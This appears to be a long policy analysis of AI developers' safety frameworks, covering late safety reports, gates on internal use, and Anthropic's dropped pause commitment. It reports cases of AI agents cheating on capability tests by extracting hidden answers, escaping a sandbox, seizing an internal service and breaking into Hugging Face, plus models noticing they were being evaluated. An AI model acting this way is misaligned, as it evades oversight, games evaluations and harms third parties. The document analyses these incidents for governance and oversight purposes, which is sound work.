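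METR (2026) ran into a larger version of this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. It was estimating the length of software task the model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours with an enormous margin of error if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these numbers robust. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. An automatic rule that approved any model below, say, 100 hours would have passed or failed this one depending on how someone had decided in advance to count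 cheating.

### Publishing the safety report after the launch

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet, but published no model card with it. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google still had not published one (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish such reports for major new models, and it made similar promises at international meetings later that year and in 2024. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had published the system card for its Deep Research product weeks late.

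xAI went further with Grok 4 in July 2025. It released the model without a system card and did not answer Fortune's questions about whether one existed, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported on 17 July. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly.

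A late report doesn't prove that the review was late, and Google and Hendrycks both said that the tests came first. Google could also argue that a delayed report still keeps a promise to publish one. But staff who must publish on launch day have to finish writing down their results and reasons by then, and may notice a gap as they do so. A delay removes that deadline. Outsiders also lose the chance to spot a mistake while few people are using the model. Soon after Grok 4's launch, users found that it searched for Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own on political subjects. Without a report, nobody outside xAI could tell whether its testers had missed this or the company had known and launched anyway.

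Reporting has improved since 2025, at least in timing, and SB 53 now legally requires large developers to publish reports promptly. OpenAI published Astra's system card on the day of the release, 3 September 2026, and has kept a public log of changes to it. Six days later it expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, and on 22 September it corrected health scores from a misconfigured evaluation. Some of those caveats would have been more useful on launch day, but publishing a report promptly and correcting it openly is much better than publishing a polished one weeks late.

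The remaining gaps are mainly in coverage and independence. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 covered the Thinking version but not the Pro version, and Google relied on its existing report for Gemini 3 Pro when it updated Deep Think. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. METR understood this to be a check only for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

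## Do the gates apply to models used only inside the company?

A company can use a model for months before the public gets it. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, according to a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic had good reason to wait, since it wanted stronger safeguards against cyberattacks first. But a gate at public release doesn't cover what a model does before then, and it never applies to a model that the company doesn't plan to release.

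Internal use can be riskier than public use in some ways. An internal model may have access to source code, passwords and the systems that train its successors, although the company's staff are less likely than strangers to ask it for help with a weapon. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

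Safety testing is also a form of internal use. Staff have to let a model try to attack computers to find out how well it can do so, and they usually switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. The model may therefore be most dangerous during testing, before the company has decided whether it is safe to release.

### What the frameworks require before internal use

| Company | What it requires or describes | Main gap |
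|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For High cyber capability, safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment; for Critical capability, safeguards during development, whether or not a release is planned | High capability in biology or AI self-improvement does not trigger the misalignment safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Approval for high-risk internal deployments, where the risk is misalignment or automated AI research | For misuse, approval only before external deployment |
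| Anthropic | A review process before internal deployment, and periodic Risk Reports that also address unreleased models | Few fixed conditions that would stop internal use |

Google's rule is the closest to a gate because somebody has to approve the deployment, although Google also decides which deployments are high-risk. OpenAI's rule is more specific about what triggers it, but the company's separate Frontier Governance Framework is looser and provides only that risk assessment "may take place" during development.

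Anthropic leaves itself the most discretion. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz found that the policy gives senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust a chance to veto big advances in capability, but he concluded that it was "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised Anthropic's supplementary second framework for containing "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility. That is a fair reason not to fix every technical detail in advance, but it doesn't explain why a company couldn't bind itself to get some approval before staff start using a much more capable model.

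### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for ways to pass the test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which took most of these actions, was a research prototype that was "never intended for public release", according to OpenAI (2026), so no release gate would have applied to it.

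OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, so the misalignment safeguards were required before any large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI had considered GPT-5.3-Codex exempt because it lacked long-range autonomy, but Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, said that the model behind the breach clearly had it, and asked "where are the safeguards now". He has a good point about autonomy, since the agents worked for days. OpenAI could still argue that it was testing the models, not deploying them, and it is unclear whether a test counts as deployment.

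The tests ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with restricted network access, and security tools monitored the surrounding systems. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not extended all the safeguards on its public products to internal tests. The models ran without the usual system prompts, safety classifiers and automatic review of their actions. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many large training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests.

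OpenAI had a reason to remove the filters, because testing with them on would have understated what the models could do. That reason doesn't justify leaving out the monitors, which could have alerted staff without stopping the models from attempting the task. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, since OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

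The staff had several warnings even without the monitors. The dates below come from that review and from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What the agents did | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages without permission and reached the internet during training | An internal team noticed some of this |
| 27 June | Set off a security alert during a cyber test | Responders traced the activity to the test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
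| 4–6 July | Overloaded an internal service and knocked it out | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, took it offline and fixed known weaknesses |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed the cyber tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | No one noticed |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No one at OpenAI noticed |
| 19–21 July | Set off an alert inside OpenAI's own network | Staff investigated, linked the activity to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

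Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been hacked. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reports, citing OpenAI security engineer Michael Dalton, that staff did not realise the models had escaped a second time until that announcement. This fits OpenAI's account of an alert three days later if the announcement helped staff understand the alert.

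The decision on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, was probably the best chance to prevent it. The responders already knew that agents were exchanging messages and using an internal service to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff may have found the warning easier to dismiss because they thought strange behaviour was normal in a hacking test, which would be an understandable mistake.

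The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. Staff had just found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They closed the routes they knew about, but the agents found another within a day. The leaders handling the incident did not understand why the messages between agents mattered, although responders had seen those messages in June and another team had seen some in May. Someone who had to approve the restart could have asked what other teams knew about the models' behaviour and whether the agents would look for another way out.

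OpenAI concluded in its own review that the incident "should never have occurred" and that weaknesses in how staff escalated early warnings contributed to it. It also acknowledged that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", whereas the technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

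OpenAI promised clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. It also now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, responders let the test continue because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. If this rule had applied then, they would have had to justify continuing.

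Like OpenAI, Anthropic lost track of its tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cyber tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but an evaluation partner's misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One case occurred in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Helen Toner told the Inquirer that the companies were moving too fast "to do things well". Speed may well have contributed, but Anthropic's cases also show that a company can miss an incident simply because nobody reads the test records.

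### Had the models reached Critical?

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

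The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In a Fortune article about the breach, Nolan (2026) reported that several experts thought the July models had met the definition. Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the internal model had, and Johnson thought it had on a plain reading. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the level but said it was conducting a thorough review.

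The critics' case is weaker on the first condition. The agents exploited several unknown flaws, but Johnson himself acknowledged that these might not have covered "all severity levels". The agents also relied partly on passwords that users had exposed on the internet, and breaking into Hugging Face doesn't prove that the models could break into many critical systems.

The critics have a better argument on the second condition. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they planned and carried out the attack by themselves. OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face was not hardened enough to count, or that the attack took many agents working together. But the second reply would not be very reassuring, because a company can run as many copies of a model as it has computers for.

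OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated on 7 August that GPT-5.6 Sol had been assessed as High. OpenAI later called a different model, Astra, the first it had designated Critical, so it evidently never gave the prototype that label. It had taken the prototype out of use by 28 July, which removed much of the immediate danger. The classification still mattered because a Critical finding would have required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards, whereas it could end a voluntary pause at any time.

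### The Astra pause

In the same August announcement, OpenAI applied a more cautious standard to Astra, which was not involved in the breach. After several days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Astra being Critical. It announced this the next day and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It did not formally decide that Astra was Critical until 1 September.

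Earlier, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had separately paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company's largest planned training run and many other tasks involving Astra were still on hold.

OpenAI allowed work to resume task by task, once each task met the new requirements:

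- Programs that run code written by a model had to do so in more strongly isolated sandboxes.
- Riskier tasks had to be cut off from the internet, so that breaking through one barrier would not be enough to reach it.
- Monitors had to cover every use of Astra with tools, including ordinary internal use as well as training and tests.
- For the largest run, OpenAI first wanted smaller training runs and tests to provide more evidence that the model was aligned and that the safeguards worked.

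OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. In its account of the restart, OpenAI says the new requirements were in place, so outsiders can tell which kinds of protection it added. It does not say what standard the evidence on alignment had to meet or who approved the restart.

The process worked as a gate on public release. OpenAI found the dangerous capability before the launch, delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and added safeguards. The delay also took substantial resources. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company then asked California to legally require monitoring during development. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control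 company, suggested this requirement could also burden OpenAI's smaller competitors.

The framework was late as a gate on development. Astra already had the abilities that worried OpenAI when staff tested it in August, and some work on it was taking place under controls that OpenAI then judged too weak. The delay is partly unavoidable, because nobody can measure an ability before a model has it. But a company can test more often during training, or apply the stricter controls before it expects a model to need them. OpenAI also introduced many of the new controls in response to the July breach, so the framework was only partly responsible for them.

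The order of events also made the formal rule less useful. By the time OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, it had already restarted the large run and judged the safeguards sufficient for release, which followed two days later. Acting on a suspicion in early August was better than waiting for certainty, but OpenAI never had to apply the framework's prescribed halt for Critical models to a model it had formally designated Critical.

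OpenAI had some evidence that Astra was safer to work with. In a test modelled on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of attempts without production safeguards, and Astra never did. But Astra often mentioned during Apollo's tests that it was being evaluated, so its behaviour in a simulation is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

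Anthropic's report, by contrast, found that the company would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards it described, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats internal use as central to the danger. It claims that catastrophic harm from misalignment is unlikely to come from external use "compared with internal usage". The report covers an unreleased model, called Model 2, and describes a review before internal deployment. For internal use, it also describes monitoring that examines models' actions afterwards and controls that can block an action, including sandboxes, classifiers and reviews of code changes.

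Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low". It also disclosed failures that outsiders would have struggled to discover. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. Contractors are easier to identify than anonymous users, so the risk per conversation was probably lower. But Anthropic had released the models on the basis that these filters were needed, and a large group of people was using the models without them.

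METR agreed that the risk from misalignment was low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

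This review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The disagreement about reasons matters in practice because the next model may not have the limits that provide protection now. Anthropic would then need better evidence about its safeguards before staff used that model, even if the previous one had caused no trouble.

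METR had much more access to Anthropic's private data for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. It published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after the date the assessment covered. Such reviews can correct a company's reasoning and improve its next report, but they come too late to determine whether staff should start using the model.

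## What happens when a company rewrites the rule, and does the law prevent it?

A company can also keep a release within its rules by loosening the rules first. In December 2025, xAI's framework still barred any model that lied at least half the time on MASK, the honesty test that Grok Code Fast 1 had failed. In June 2026, xAI replaced that limit with a general promise to judge whether each risk was acceptable. It could now release a model that lied as often as Grok Code Fast 1 if it judged the risk acceptable. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI companies revise their frameworks, found no published account by xAI of what it had changed.

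Meta was more open about loosening a rule. Its old framework prohibited staff from releasing a model at the "high" risk level. The 2026 version allows release if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate, and Meta listed the change in its changelog. The practical difference may be small, since the old version also required staff to reduce the risk.

A release under a loosened rule complies with the company's current rules, and the loosening is hard to notice. An auditor who reads only the current framework will treat any previously loosened rules as the normal standard. But some old rules should be dropped, so the company's reasons for the change matter.

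### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

The best-documented case is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and activated the third, ASL-3, in May 2025, mainly to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. It left the higher levels largely undefined.

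Anthropic had already softened the commitment in 2024, when it said that if it could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Version 2.2 still required Anthropic to pause training if a new model matched one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not yet ready, but version 3.0 also removed this requirement.

Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote in the old commitment also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to act. Since the change, Anthropic instead starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

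Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

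Anthropic will rarely have that much evidence about its rivals' unreleased models, so these promises are unlikely to delay much. It also promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever others do, and to publish regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals it does not treat as binding. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

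### Anthropic's reasons

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and defended it in a personal post, Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He first argues that Anthropic could not have met the old requirements. People generally understood the higher levels to require protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defences in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models enough to have a similar effect. In an announcement with the same title as the policy, Anthropic (2026) cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the very highest level of security "currently not possible".

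Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by one company would make the world safer. He expects some competitors to treat it as an opportunity. He doesn't expect it to persuade governments either, because of a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a model is safe but can't show that it is dangerous. Anthropic has been in this zone on biological weapons risk since at least May 2025. Its models pass most of the quick tests, and a laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

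The third argument concerns the rule's effects inside Anthropic. Karnofsky worries that, besides creating pressure to find that models fell below the thresholds, the rule drew effort towards the wrong safeguards. Security staff worked hard on limiting how much data could leave Anthropic's systems, which makes it harder to steal a model. He thinks the company may have neglected many smaller, duller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

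Karnofsky does credit the old policy with one partial success. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something very like it. He thinks most of the pressure came from a public goal that the company's leaders supported, and less from the threat of a pause. He therefore hopes the Roadmap will work about as well, though he admits this is an open question. Some early evidence supports this hope. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met a goal for automated safety testing in October, almost three months early. However, Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and meeting it didn't require delaying a profitable model.

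Finally, Karnofsky wanted to change the rule before Anthropic reached the higher thresholds, because dropping it at the last moment would have taught other companies that they could abandon a safety commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He had been pushing for the revision since February 2025, so it was not a quick fix for a single launch.

His argument about distorted judgement is the most persuasive, because he saw the distortion happen and the argument doesn't make his employer look good. The argument about competitors has some merit too, but almost every developer can point to a less careful rival, so it could nearly always be used to justify proceeding.

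### The critics' reply

Many critics accept that a unilateral pause would have been a mistake, but they complain that Anthropic benefited from a promise and then broke it. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. But Habryka also said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When someone complained online that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that they were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy.

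Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, though he accepts that the company is responsible for giving the impression of a stronger commitment. The policy did reserve that right, but this doesn't fully answer the complaint that people chose to work for Anthropic, or stopped criticising it, partly because they believed it would pause. Habryka argues that the company benefited from that belief whether or not anyone meant to mislead them. Ruben Bloom, another critic, saw a pattern, because employees had earlier assured him that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and it later did.

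Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that the investors and computing suppliers behind expensive training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to favour it. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, and that admitting this was better than leaving in place a promise it would not follow. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without adding Risk Reports. They also think Anthropic could have kept more unconditional promises with little downside, such as requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level.

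Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped commitments to pause. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, but the trend it describes matches Zhu's findings.

Anthropic slowed down later in 2026, though no rule required it to. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November the company paused general releases of new advanced models and delayed the start of its next model's training by six weeks, from November to January. It also began waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Dario Amodei said the training delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. Because the delays were costly,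 they are evidence against the most cynical reading of version 3.0. But Anthropic chose how long they would last and can end them at any time.

### A second framework for the law

Breaking the old pause commitment might not have been illegal anyway. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, as the policy it would be legally required to follow. Gallagher says this left the company with a detailed policy that has no legal force and a vague one that is legally binding. According to her, the compliance framework defines risk levels but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

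Because Anthropic has two documents, a court could find it in full compliance with the law even if it ignored its main, better-known policy. The company reasonably explains that laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways, and that it wanted to keep its main policy focused on the risks it considers most important. There is also a good argument for letting companies set ambitious goals without legal penalties for missing them, because they would otherwise set easier ones.

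Commitments can also lose detail when they move between the two documents. Version 2.2 of the main policy called for plans to audit security, which Anthropic expected to include regular tests by expert red-teamers with an established reputation. This was gone from version 3.0, and Zhu traced it to the compliance framework. In the closest passage there, Anthropic commits only to testing its security controls regularly and having them independently reviewed. Anthropic did not mention the move in its account of version 3.0.

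Outsiders also cannot easily check how the compliance framework itself has changed. Its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has removed the first three from the site that hosted them.

### How much change do companies disclose?

Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Seven of the developers had published at least two numbered or dated versions. He compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, including new ones. He counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly they had to act, what they had to disclose or what followed from a result.

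Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about each material change. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it announced the clause that lets it adjust safeguards after a rival's release. But it left out of its list of twelve changes the footnote that ordinarily exempts fine-tuned versions of weaker models from extra safety measures, a kind of change Zhu called silent. Other changes were partly announced. Google, for example, said it had "sharpened" its capability thresholds, but in one of them it had removed the numerical example of AI progress running at twice its earlier rate.

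If *M* is the number of material changes, *S* the number of silent ones and *P* the number partly announced, there are two versions of what Zhu calls the silent revision rate:

- Strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*
- Lenient rate = *S* / *M*

Companies published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve pairs. xAI published none for the other four. Across the eight, Zhu counted 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. The strict rate counts both groups and was 252/392, or 64%. The lenient rate counts only the silent changes and was 118/392, or 30%. The last column of the table leaves out new commitments.

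| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changes to old commitments that weakened them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, Beta to version 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
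| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, version 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

Anthropic explained its 3.0 revision in more than 14,000 words, but left 58 of the 86 material changes unannounced or only partly announced. One of them removed a rare numerical trigger. The old policy required a full assessment when a model was notably better on risk-related tests, which Anthropic defined as a fourfold increase in a measure called effective compute, or when six months of improvements had built up. Anthropic announced the new schedule of Risk Reports but not the removal of the fourfold trigger.

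Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure makes the frameworks look somewhat worse than they are, because it excludes 173 new commitments and counts a change as a weakening even if it also strengthened the commitment in some way. Without those mixed changes, the share falls to 70%.

Companies mentioned weakenings and strengthenings about equally often, but they were more likely to be vague about the weakenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the weakenings. The people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have added.

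The study's biggest limitation is that Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Claude models did the first pass and the reliability checks, and Zhu, who had written the coding rules and whose hypothesis was being tested, settled the disagreements. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. The coders agreed well on which changes were material but less well on which ones the companies had announced. On whether changes had been announced, two further Claude models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's codes on a standard measure of agreement, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

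The lenient rate is especially uncertain. It was 53% before Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and 30% afterwards, while the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%. The rates also depend on how finely the text is divided, and the strict rate fell to 49% when Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments. Without figures for other industries, nobody can tell whether AI companies are unusually bad at this. The study is good evidence that companies' accounts are incomplete, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

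A marked-up copy, or redline, largely solves the disclosure problem. Anthropic's redline of version 3.1 against 3.0 showed all five material changes, while its written summaries fully identified only three. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0.

### What the laws require

SB 53 does not stop a developer from weakening its framework. A large developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under that wording, a company could apparently loosen a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change almost a month later. Anthropic sets a stricter deadline in its policy, promising to publish each new version by the day it takes effect.

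The law covers companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. They generally have 15 days to tell California's regulators when unauthorised access to a model, or loss of control of one, leads to injury or damage, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These duties give the state information that a company could otherwise keep to itself, but they apply after something has gone wrong.

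New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, Gallagher explains. The European Union's code of practice imposes similar duties on the companies that sign it. According to Zhu, they must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and include a changelog with each update, explaining how and why the framework changed. They must also send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, so the office can compare versions itself instead of relying on companies' summaries. But a vague changelog could still satisfy the code, which does not forbid companies from weakening their commitments.

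There is no sign so far that these duties have made companies more open. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to tell whether the law made a difference.

The duty to follow a framework is a stronger check, but the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex shows that it may be hard to enforce. To win, California's attorney general would have to show that OpenAI had misinterpreted its own wording. Gallagher notes that no independent body settles such disputes before a launch. Once OpenAI clarifies the wording, a similar release could clearly comply.

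The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Gallagher compares this with Anthropic's revenue, which was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year when she wrote. At that rate, Anthropic would earn $1 million in less than half an hour. The fine alone is unlikely to delay an important launch, though bad publicity or a lawsuit from investors might worry a company more.

### The White House accord

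The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks, according to Gallagher. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a safety accord, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

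The companies agreed to monitor their systems more closely during training, set up internal teams to review the controls and bring in outside auditors, according to Business Today's *Trump’s AI push*. But they can choose their own auditors and need not publish the findings. The accord is voluntary, as CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports. It specifies no penalties and gives the government no binding power of oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

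Outside audits could still be useful, particularly for controls on internal models that the public never sees. But under the accord, as under the companies' own frameworks, a company can abandon a promise it finds too burdensome, and the government could not use the accord to make the company keep it.

### Flexible rules or fixed minimums?

The case for flexibility is strongest for technical details. Nobody in 2023 knew which safeguards would work best in 2026, and Anthropic's experience suggests that even well-meant requirements can lead staff to work on the wrong ones. Karnofsky also warns that people who think a rule is unreasonable will follow its wording while ignoring its purpose. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites as a defender of SB 53's approach, argues that technologists should lead because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

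But Karnofsky's and Kaplan's main reason for dropping the pause is also a good argument for a legal minimum. If pausing while its competitors carried on would have put Anthropic at too great a disadvantage, a rule that bound all of them would remove much of that disadvantage, though companies in other countries might not be covered. Gallagher similarly says the old policy failed because it "applied to Anthropic alone". She adds that independent audits would achieve little without a legal minimum, because an auditor can only check a company against its own standards, however weak.

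Her model is financial accounting in the United States, where an expert nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it, so companies don't write the rules for their own audits. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed something similar for AI, in which the government would set the required outcomes and license competing private bodies to decide how to achieve them. The technical methods could then change without companies deciding what level of safety is sufficient. The private bodies would need close supervision, though, because developers would have an incentive to choose the most lenient one.

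Amodei now supports legal minimums as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and the overall pace of development. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents these as the least that effective legislation should contain.

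Zhu proposes a more modest law that would let companies change their frameworks but require them to list every material change and say whether it strengthened or weakened a commitment. This would take little work, since the company already has both versions. The list would be even more useful if companies had to publish it before applying the new rule to a release, because regulators and the public could then object before the model launched.

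## Why do fast paths become routine?

A company can end up sending most of its changes through the fast path without changing any written rule, and usually without anyone deciding that it should. At each launch, someone weighs the delay against the risk of going ahead, and several things bias that comparison towards going ahead. Delays are easier to see than the harm a review prevents. Past exceptions that ended well make the next one look safe. The fast path saves more time when reviewers are busy. A manager who grants an exception rarely knows how many her colleagues have granted.

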